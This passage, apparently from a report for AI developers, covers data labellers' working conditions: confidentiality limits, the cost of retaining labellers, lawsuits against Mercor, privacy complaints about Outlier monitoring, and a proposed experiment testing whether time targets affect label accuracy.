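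Dzieza found that confidentiality rules often stop labellers from naming the client or describing their work in detail, so they struggle to prove their skill to the next vendor. A developer who finds good labellers should therefore ask the vendor to bring the same people back.

Another option is to keep some labellers on the payroll between batches. Paying ten experienced labellers for ten hours a week each during a two-week pause would cost $8,000. That is as much as training a new team of 50, but the labellers could use the time to audit the last batch and find gaps in the instructions.

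Low pay and close control also carry legal risks. Dzieza reports that three class actions were filed against Mercor in six months, accusing it of treating workers as independent contractors while controlling them like employees. The $16 rate was below California's minimum wage, but a supervisor said people there could stay on the project. If courts decide that labellers are employees, vendors may have to pay for overtime and breaks, and will probably pass some of the cost on to their clients.

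Monitoring is also disputed. Vendors say they need tracking software to record hours accurately and to stop labellers from using AI. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four European countries on 27 October 2026 about Outlier, Scale AI's platform for labellers. Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day, saying it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them. Regulators have not found any wrongdoing.

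A developer can run an experiment, rather than rely on testimony, to find out whether working conditions affect its own data. It could randomly give half the labellers a target of six minutes per item and the other half nine, then compare their answers on the same hidden test items. If accuracy is 80% in one group and 85% in the other, about 900 answers from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $40 an hour, the labelling would cost about $9,000. The test would need more answers if only a few people took part, because one careless labeller could then distort a group's result.
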